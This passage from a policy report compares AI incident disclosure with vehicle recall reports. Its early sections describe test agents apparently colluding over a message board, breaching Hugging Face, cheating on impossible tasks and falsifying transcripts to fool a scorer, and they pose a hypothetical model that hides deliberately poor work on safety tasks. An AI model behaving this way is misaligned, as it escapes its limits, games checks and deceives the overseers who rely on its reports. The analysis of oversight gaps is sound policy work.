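| Resumed testing in July after a security incident | It had taken some protective measures, and the leaders responding did not know the significance of earlier warning signs |

OpenAI later tested how much some of these choices mattered. It found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI designed the tests with hindsight, so the results may overstate how well the remedies work.

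The choice of tasks also contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack. OpenAI knew that the test was very difficult and that some tasks might have no known solution. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually ones that had unintentionally been given an impossible task. That makes the impossible tasks look more like a flaw in the test than a decision.

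Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They traced how about 1,200 agents came to use a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their report is the best outside account of what the agents did, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI built the test the way it did. According to Mission Local, the investigators agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how effective its safeguards were. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

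### Why the attack produced no public incident report

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the attack with California's four kinds of critical safety incident. New York and Illinois use the same definition. Only the deception category could apply, because the other three require harm that the attack did not cause. They thought the testing condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. They were unsure about the deception condition, because nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had hidden anything. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy.

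State officials had decided by August 10 that the attack fell below the threshold. Sixteen days later, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle it, because in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a person. Either way, outsiders can look for such evidence only after a developer has had to decide whether to file.

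Even if a report had been filed, it would have disclosed little. Arnold and Llerena list what readers would need to know about the test, including how hard the environment was to escape, what incentives the agents had and whether similar incidents had happened before. California's form has no questions about anything on their list.

The closest thing to an official explanation is therefore a lawsuit by the California Attorney General, who alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment. That would be a decision to accept a known risk. OpenAI's own account supports part of the allegation, because it says staff saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board in late May. OpenAI maintains that the leaders who handled the security incident in July did not know how significant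 these observations were. A court may have to decide what the company as a whole knew.

The state's powers have also exposed a gap in the voluntary disclosures. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. The investigators still got little detail. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

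The EU's AI Office also sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use, so full answers should explain much of the test's design. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

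Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was for internal use only, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, was also involved. No public official record yet explains why OpenAI isolated the test as it did, and the fullest explanation is the one OpenAI published voluntarily.

### A hypothetical model that hides poor work

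Some learned behaviour would be hard to report under any of these laws. Suppose a developer uses a model to write code for safety research, and staff notice that it does worse work than it is capable of and doesn't say so. They give it the same 100 tasks twice. It completes 30 when the tasks are described as safety research and 50 when they are described as ordinary programming.

Nobody specified this behaviour. Suppose also that the model's written reasoning shows ethical doubts about some of the tasks, such as training another model to deceive people, and that the developer would have let the model refuse those tasks openly.

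That makes it awkward to call the behaviour a defect. A car that brakes at 60% of its normal force has a defect because everyone agrees what brakes are for. Here the developer could accept unfinished work on some tasks, and the fault would be that the model hid it. On a form with fields for "the defect" and "the remedy", the developer would have to choose whether to describe a model that worked too little or one that was not honest about refusing. The first description suggests making the model do the work, and the second suggests letting it decline openly.

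This case would fit California's definition of an incident better than most of the real cases, because the model misleads its developer during ordinary work. But it is unclear whether the model is trying to get around controls, or whether a gap of 20 tasks in 100 shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even if the developer reported it, the public would learn the details only if the developer chose to publish them.

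### How the cases came out

Counting the three Grok episodes separately and the lawsuits over deaths as one case gives seven real cases.

| Case | What the company decided | Who revealed it, and when | Would a duty have applied? | Would the public have seen the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | To train on users' ratings, and to launch despite testers' doubts | OpenAI, May 2025 | Probably not | No |
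| Meta's rules on children | What its chatbots could acceptably say | Reuters, from a leak, August 2025 | No incident to report | No |
| Grok, February | To ignore certain sources (an employee's change, according to xAI) | Users who read the instructions, February 2025 | Probably not | No |
| Grok, May | To give a set response on a political topic (unauthorised, according to xAI) | xAI, May 2025 | Probably not | No |
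| Grok, July | To allow "politically incorrect" claims; old instructions also returned by accident | xAI, July 2025 | Probably not | No |
| Deaths linked to chatbots | Allegedly, to release a product despite known risks | Plaintiffs, from 2025 | Probably in the EU | No |
| Hugging Face attack | To test without the usual safeguards and monitors | OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Not in California, according to officials; disputed in the EU | No |

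Four of the seven decisions became public through a company statement, one through a leak, one through lawsuits and one through outsiders inspecting the product. None became public through a compulsory filing. In the four cases with a company statement, the company explained what had happened only after people outside it had encountered the results.

These cases were chosen because they became famous, so they cannot show how often the duties would reveal design decisions. Decisions that nobody noticed are missing here for the same reason they are missing from recall reports. The totals also depend on how cases are counted, and treating the Grok episodes as one case would leave five.

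The zero is also weaker evidence against the duties than it looks. Most of these decisions became public before California's duties began, and because the state keeps incident reports confidential, the table could not include a decision that a developer reported properly but never mentioned elsewhere. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

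## Whether the public can use the records

California keeps AI incident reports from the public, but anyone may read a vehicle recall report. That right does little for people who cannot find the report, understand it or get it in time to act on it.

### A search for one answer

Suppose a parent in Austin, Texas, sees an empty Waymo car drive past a stopped school bus and wants to know why. NHTSA's website contains an answer, but the parent could get lost at any of these steps:

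1. Find the recall. People mainly use NHTSA's recalls page to look up their own car by its VIN, which the parent doesn't have. Searching for the model, a Jaguar I-Pace, would probably bring up only Jaguar's own recalls. Waymo filed this one as an equipment recall (hence the E in 25E084), called the product "5th Generation ADS", short for automated driving system, and did not mention Jaguar.
2. Get past the summary. *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), an unofficial copy of NHTSA's listing, puts the recall under "Electrical System" and describes only the outcome. Its standard advice is to look up the VIN and contact an authorised Waymo dealer, but Waymo has no dealers.
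3. Open the attachment. Waymo's explanation is in the recall report, a PDF attached to the listing. CarScoops noticed that the listing had no such report at first, so an early visitor would have had to come back. The summary does not contain the phrase "priority vehicles", so searching the summaries for it would not help.
4. Find the right field. The cause field is empty. The explanation is in the second paragraph of the defect field, where the key sentence is 56 words long. In plain English, the software sometimes judged that the car was in the bus's way, so the car drove on.
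5. Find the investigation. Waymo did not mention in its chronology that NHTSA was investigating, so the parent would have no reason to look for PE25013, or for RQ26006, the recall query that followed it.
6. Check that the explanation fits the incident. Waymo's recall report covers only one reason for passing a bus.

A parent who skipped the last step could easily reach the wrong conclusion. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on January 12, 2026. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

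The remote worker made a mistake, but Waymo had presumably decided that a single reply from a remote worker could let the car proceed. That design decision does not appear in the recall report. The parent would have to find it on the website of a different agency, which has not yet determined the probable cause.

It is also hard to find out how often Waymo's cars pass school buses. Waymo reported 12 citations, while Claims Journal gives 19 violations in Austin and 6 in Atlanta. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA's summary of the recall query lists 8 citations from Austin and marks the total as confidential. Adding these figures would be a mistake, because a citation is not the same as a violation and the counts may overlap. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to calculate a rate, but no public answer was known by early December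 2026.

Professional readers also make mistakes. Waymo finished installing the fix on November 17, but the introduction to GovTech's *Waymo Taxis Recalled After Passing School Bus Stop Signs* suggests that a software update on that date may have caused the problem. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* has nearly the same text without this error, so the error probably arose when someone condensed the story.

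In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that NHTSA make its recall website easier to use. The audit focused mainly on helping owners check their cars for recalls. No known study has tested whether ordinary readers can tell from a recall report that the company chose the behaviour described in it.

### How long the reports took

The table shows how many days passed before each company's report. The count starts at the release of Tesla's deliberate feature, and at the first known event for the others.

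| Recall | Start of the count | Date of the report | Days | Who knew first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, flooded roads | April 20, 2026 | May 1, 2026 | 11 | Waymo, whose empty car entered the water |
| Waymo, construction zones | April 11, 2026 | June 12, 2026 | 62 | Unclear |
| Waymo, school buses | September 22, 2025 | December 8, 2025 | 77 | Bystanders saw the behaviour, and Waymo found the reason |
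| Tesla, rolling stops | October 20, 2020 | January 27, 2022 | 464 | Tesla |
| Waymo, gates and chains | December 4, 2022 | May 12, 2025 | 890 | Waymo, by its own account |

The median is 77 days, though five recalls are too few to show what is typical. The report dates come from NHTSA's acknowledgement letters, except for the school-bus date, which comes from the unofficial copy of the listing.

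Using the date on the posted report instead would make three of the delays look longer. For example, the flood report has a May 6 version, but NHTSA dates Waymo's report May 1. The file names do not show the order of the versions. The file name for the July version of the construction-zone report ends in a lower number (3773) than the one for the June version (7637).

The longest delay involved 1,212 Waymo cars that could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, citing seven collisions, and Waymo later reported nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo wrote that it had already identified the problem and was working on software updates when the investigation began. It finished updating its cars on December 26, 2024, and filed the recall report 137 days later.

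Waymo may also have missed the legal deadline of five working days for this report. Its Safety Board decided on the recall on May 1, 2025, and NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025) dates the report May 12, seven working days later. NHTSA did not object in its letter, and the formal determination of a defect may have come after the board's decision. But an outsider can at least raise the question using two short documents.

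In the school bus case, people outside Waymo noticed the behaviour early but could not have known the reason for it. On November 24, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo about the Austin school district's list of 19 incidents and asked whether the company planned to file a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one eight days later. The recall report's chronology omits the email, so anyone who relied on the report would not learn that NHTSA had asked about a recall before the board's decision.

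A report does not become public as soon as it is filed. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that Waymo's notice would appear on NHTSA's website in the days after the filing.

Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reported that Waymo filed its November 2026 recall over closed freeway lanes days after the state regulator's ban. By then the public had reason to worry about the cars, but no explanation of why they entered closed lanes.

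### Why passengers receive no notice

Waymo owns all its cars, so it sends no recall letters. The law does not treat passengers as owners, even if they were in the car when the defect appeared. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes a video about a Bay Area couple who said police followed their Waymo as it sped through a construction zone.

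This arrangement makes sense if the only purpose of a notice is to get a car repaired. Owners often ignore recall letters, and NHTSA (2026) reports an average completion rate of 73.4% for vehicle recalls from 2024, while Waymo can update every car itself. But a notice also tells people what the car might do, and passengers may want to know that before they book another ride.

Waymo could send recent passengers a short notice, with a link to the recall report, through the app they use to book rides. Sending it would cost Waymo little, but a notice that arrived after the fix would not help anyone avoid the danger, and frequent notices about minor faults would teach people to ignore them. The notice would also not reach the parents of children who use school buses, most of whom may never have ridden in a Waymo.

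### Who reads the records

Most people probably rely on journalists to learn what is in a recall report. Stumpf read Tesla's rolling-stop report closely enough to tell readers that Tesla had programmed the behaviour deliberately, although Stumpf got the start date wrong.

Senators also depend on intermediaries. In June 2026, Markey and Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about the safety claims Tesla makes for FSD and the limits of the agency's crash data. None of the 16 footnotes in their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) cites a recall report or a document from an NHTSA investigation file. The senators relied mainly on a Reuters investigation, other news articles, NHTSA's general description of its crash data and the work of Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer. Recall reports may not have suited their purpose, but if Senate staff get much of their evidence from reporters, most citizens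 will too.

Academic researchers tend to use the crash spreadsheets, which are easier to analyse than PDFs. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compares crashes involving automated and human-driven cars. Such research can show when crashes are more likely, for example at dusk or during turns, but not whether a company chose the behaviour that led to them.

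Lawyers can use a recall report more directly, because the company wrote it and cannot easily disown it. But American courts have disagreed about whether a jury may treat a recall as evidence of a defect.

### Whether the regulator can keep up

Outsiders can do little with these records unless NHTSA has time to read them and ask further questions. The Transportation Department's Inspector General criticised NHTSA's defects office in 2015 for weaknesses in how it collected and analysed data. In 2023 the Inspector General found that the office was still missing its own targets for completing investigations. Reuters reported in 2025 that the agency was losing more than a quarter of its staff.

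The investigations of automated driving and driver assistance have been slow:

| Investigation | How long it took |
|---|---|
| Phantom braking in Teslas | More than four years, ending without a recall |
| FSD in poor visibility | 17 months as a preliminary evaluation, and still open as an engineering analysis |
| Waymo and school buses | Just over a year, followed by a recall query |
| Waymo and roadside barriers | A year from its opening to the recall |

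These are prominent cases, and simpler investigations may go faster. Extensions for companies also account for some of the time.

The number of recalls NHTSA prompted did not fall immediately after it lost staff. It counted 123 recalls that it had influenced in 2025, up from 47 in 2024 and the most since 2014. NHTSA's figures do not show why the number rose, and they include recalls for tyres, child seats and failures to meet specific safety standards. Finding a part that breaks a written standard may take much less work than finding out why a trained driving system ignored a row of cones.

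### Proposals to collect more data

Markey and Blumenthal want NHTSA to require more than crash reports. Under their proposal, companies would disclose how many cars they operate, how many miles those cars travel and the data behind public safety claims. Companies would also report events that don't involve a crash, such as traffic violations, unplanned stops, obstruction of emergency vehicles and incidents involving school buses.

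The first known school-bus event in Waymo's recall report involved no collision and no citation, so Waymo did not have to report it as a crash. A public report of that event might have revealed the behaviour weeks earlier, but not necessarily the reason for it, since a company could write "passed a school bus" and leave out the rule about priority vehicles.

NHTSA describes its crash-reporting order as an early-warning system for defects, and says it did not design the order to compare companies. More data would also bring disputes over definitions, such as whether a robotaxi that stops by design has made an "unplanned" stop. A small company would have to build a system to record the data, although a robotaxi operator probably needs one anyway. Waymo, for example, found its first school-bus event through its own monitoring.

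Congress could order part of the change through the AV Safety Data Act, a bill introduced in January 2026 that would make NHTSA require reports of miles travelled, unplanned stops and certain injuries (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

Consumer Reports wants to change when the duty to report begins. A company now has to report a crash only after it receives notice of the crash, so a company that collects little crash data has less to report. Ford learned of a fatal San Antonio crash involving its BlueCruise driver-assistance system two weeks later, from a social media post. It learned of another, in Philadelphia, when federal investigators contacted it a month after the crash. Ford had a programme that collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not set it up to transmit crash data.

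Consumer Reports proposes that a company that can receive data from its cars or monitor their performance should have to identify and report incidents. This would close the gap, but it could also discourage carmakers from building that capability, and drivers may not want closer monitoring. Consumer Reports cites its own survey, in which 89% of Americans said self-driving companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators. That is strong support for reporting, but the question was not about publishing the reports.

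A more ambitious proposal would make developers explain their designs before anything goes wrong. *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety* (D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues, 2024) calls federal recall authority "limited and reactive" and discusses requiring a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The nuclear and maritime industries already submit such cases to independent bodies. A safety case for a robotaxi might have to explain why the car gives way to buses and how it avoids passing a bus that is letting children off.

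A safety case would describe more design decisions than any recall report. It would contain more trade secrets and take much longer to read, so the public might get only a summary. The regulator would need enough specialists to challenge the safety case's argument, or the developer's account of its design might go untested.

### Asking whether the company intended the behaviour

A smaller change would do more to reveal design decisions. NHTSA could add these questions to the recall form: "Did anyone at the company specify this behaviour, or know about it and keep the system in use? If so, under what conditions does it occur, and why did the company allow it?"

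A yes-or-no question about intention would not be enough. Waymo could truthfully have answered that it never intended its cars to pass stopped school buses, without mentioning the feature that led them to do so. Asking what Waymo knew would also reveal its decision to keep the cars running while it prepared the fix. For the flooded roads, the answer could show whether the cars slowed without stopping because of a rule, a learned behavior or a failure.

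NHTSA would have to put the question in the regulation as well as on the form, or companies could leave it blank, as Waymo has done with the cause field.

The extra work would be modest. If answering the question took an hour, it would add 2.5% to the 40 hours that NHTSA estimates a major carmaker spends on a recall report. The burden would be greater for small firms, so NHTSA could limit the question to behaviour that software controls, which would exempt a trailer maker with a bad weld. A company worried about trade secrets could state that a threshold exists and ask NHTSA to withhold the number.

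Liability is a harder problem. An admission that managers knew about a behaviour could be expensive in court, so lawyers would edit the answer carefully, and a company might not investigate a behaviour, to avoid knowing about it. Companies may also write less once they realise people read their reports. Tesla listed seven precise conditions in its rolling-stop report, which drew attention from reporters and two senators. Less than two years later, it left the cause field empty in its Autopilot recall. But Tesla also disputed NHTSA's analysis in the Autopilot case, which gave it another reason to say little.

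Waymo's reports, by contrast, have become more specific. In the gates-and-chains report of May 2025, Waymo blamed "the manner in which the object was detected" or how the system responded, which covers almost any failure, and described the remedy only as "a new software update". Seven months later, while reporters and a school district were watching closely, it explained the feature behind the school-bus incidents. Its final construction-zone report described the change in priorities and the new reduction in speed.

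Two companies are too few to show how the rest would react, but Waymo's example suggests that public attention does not always lead to vaguer reports. The risk of evasive answers seems worth taking, because companies can already leave out their reasons without breaking any rule. If a company evaded a compulsory question, NHTSA could at least order it to answer properly.
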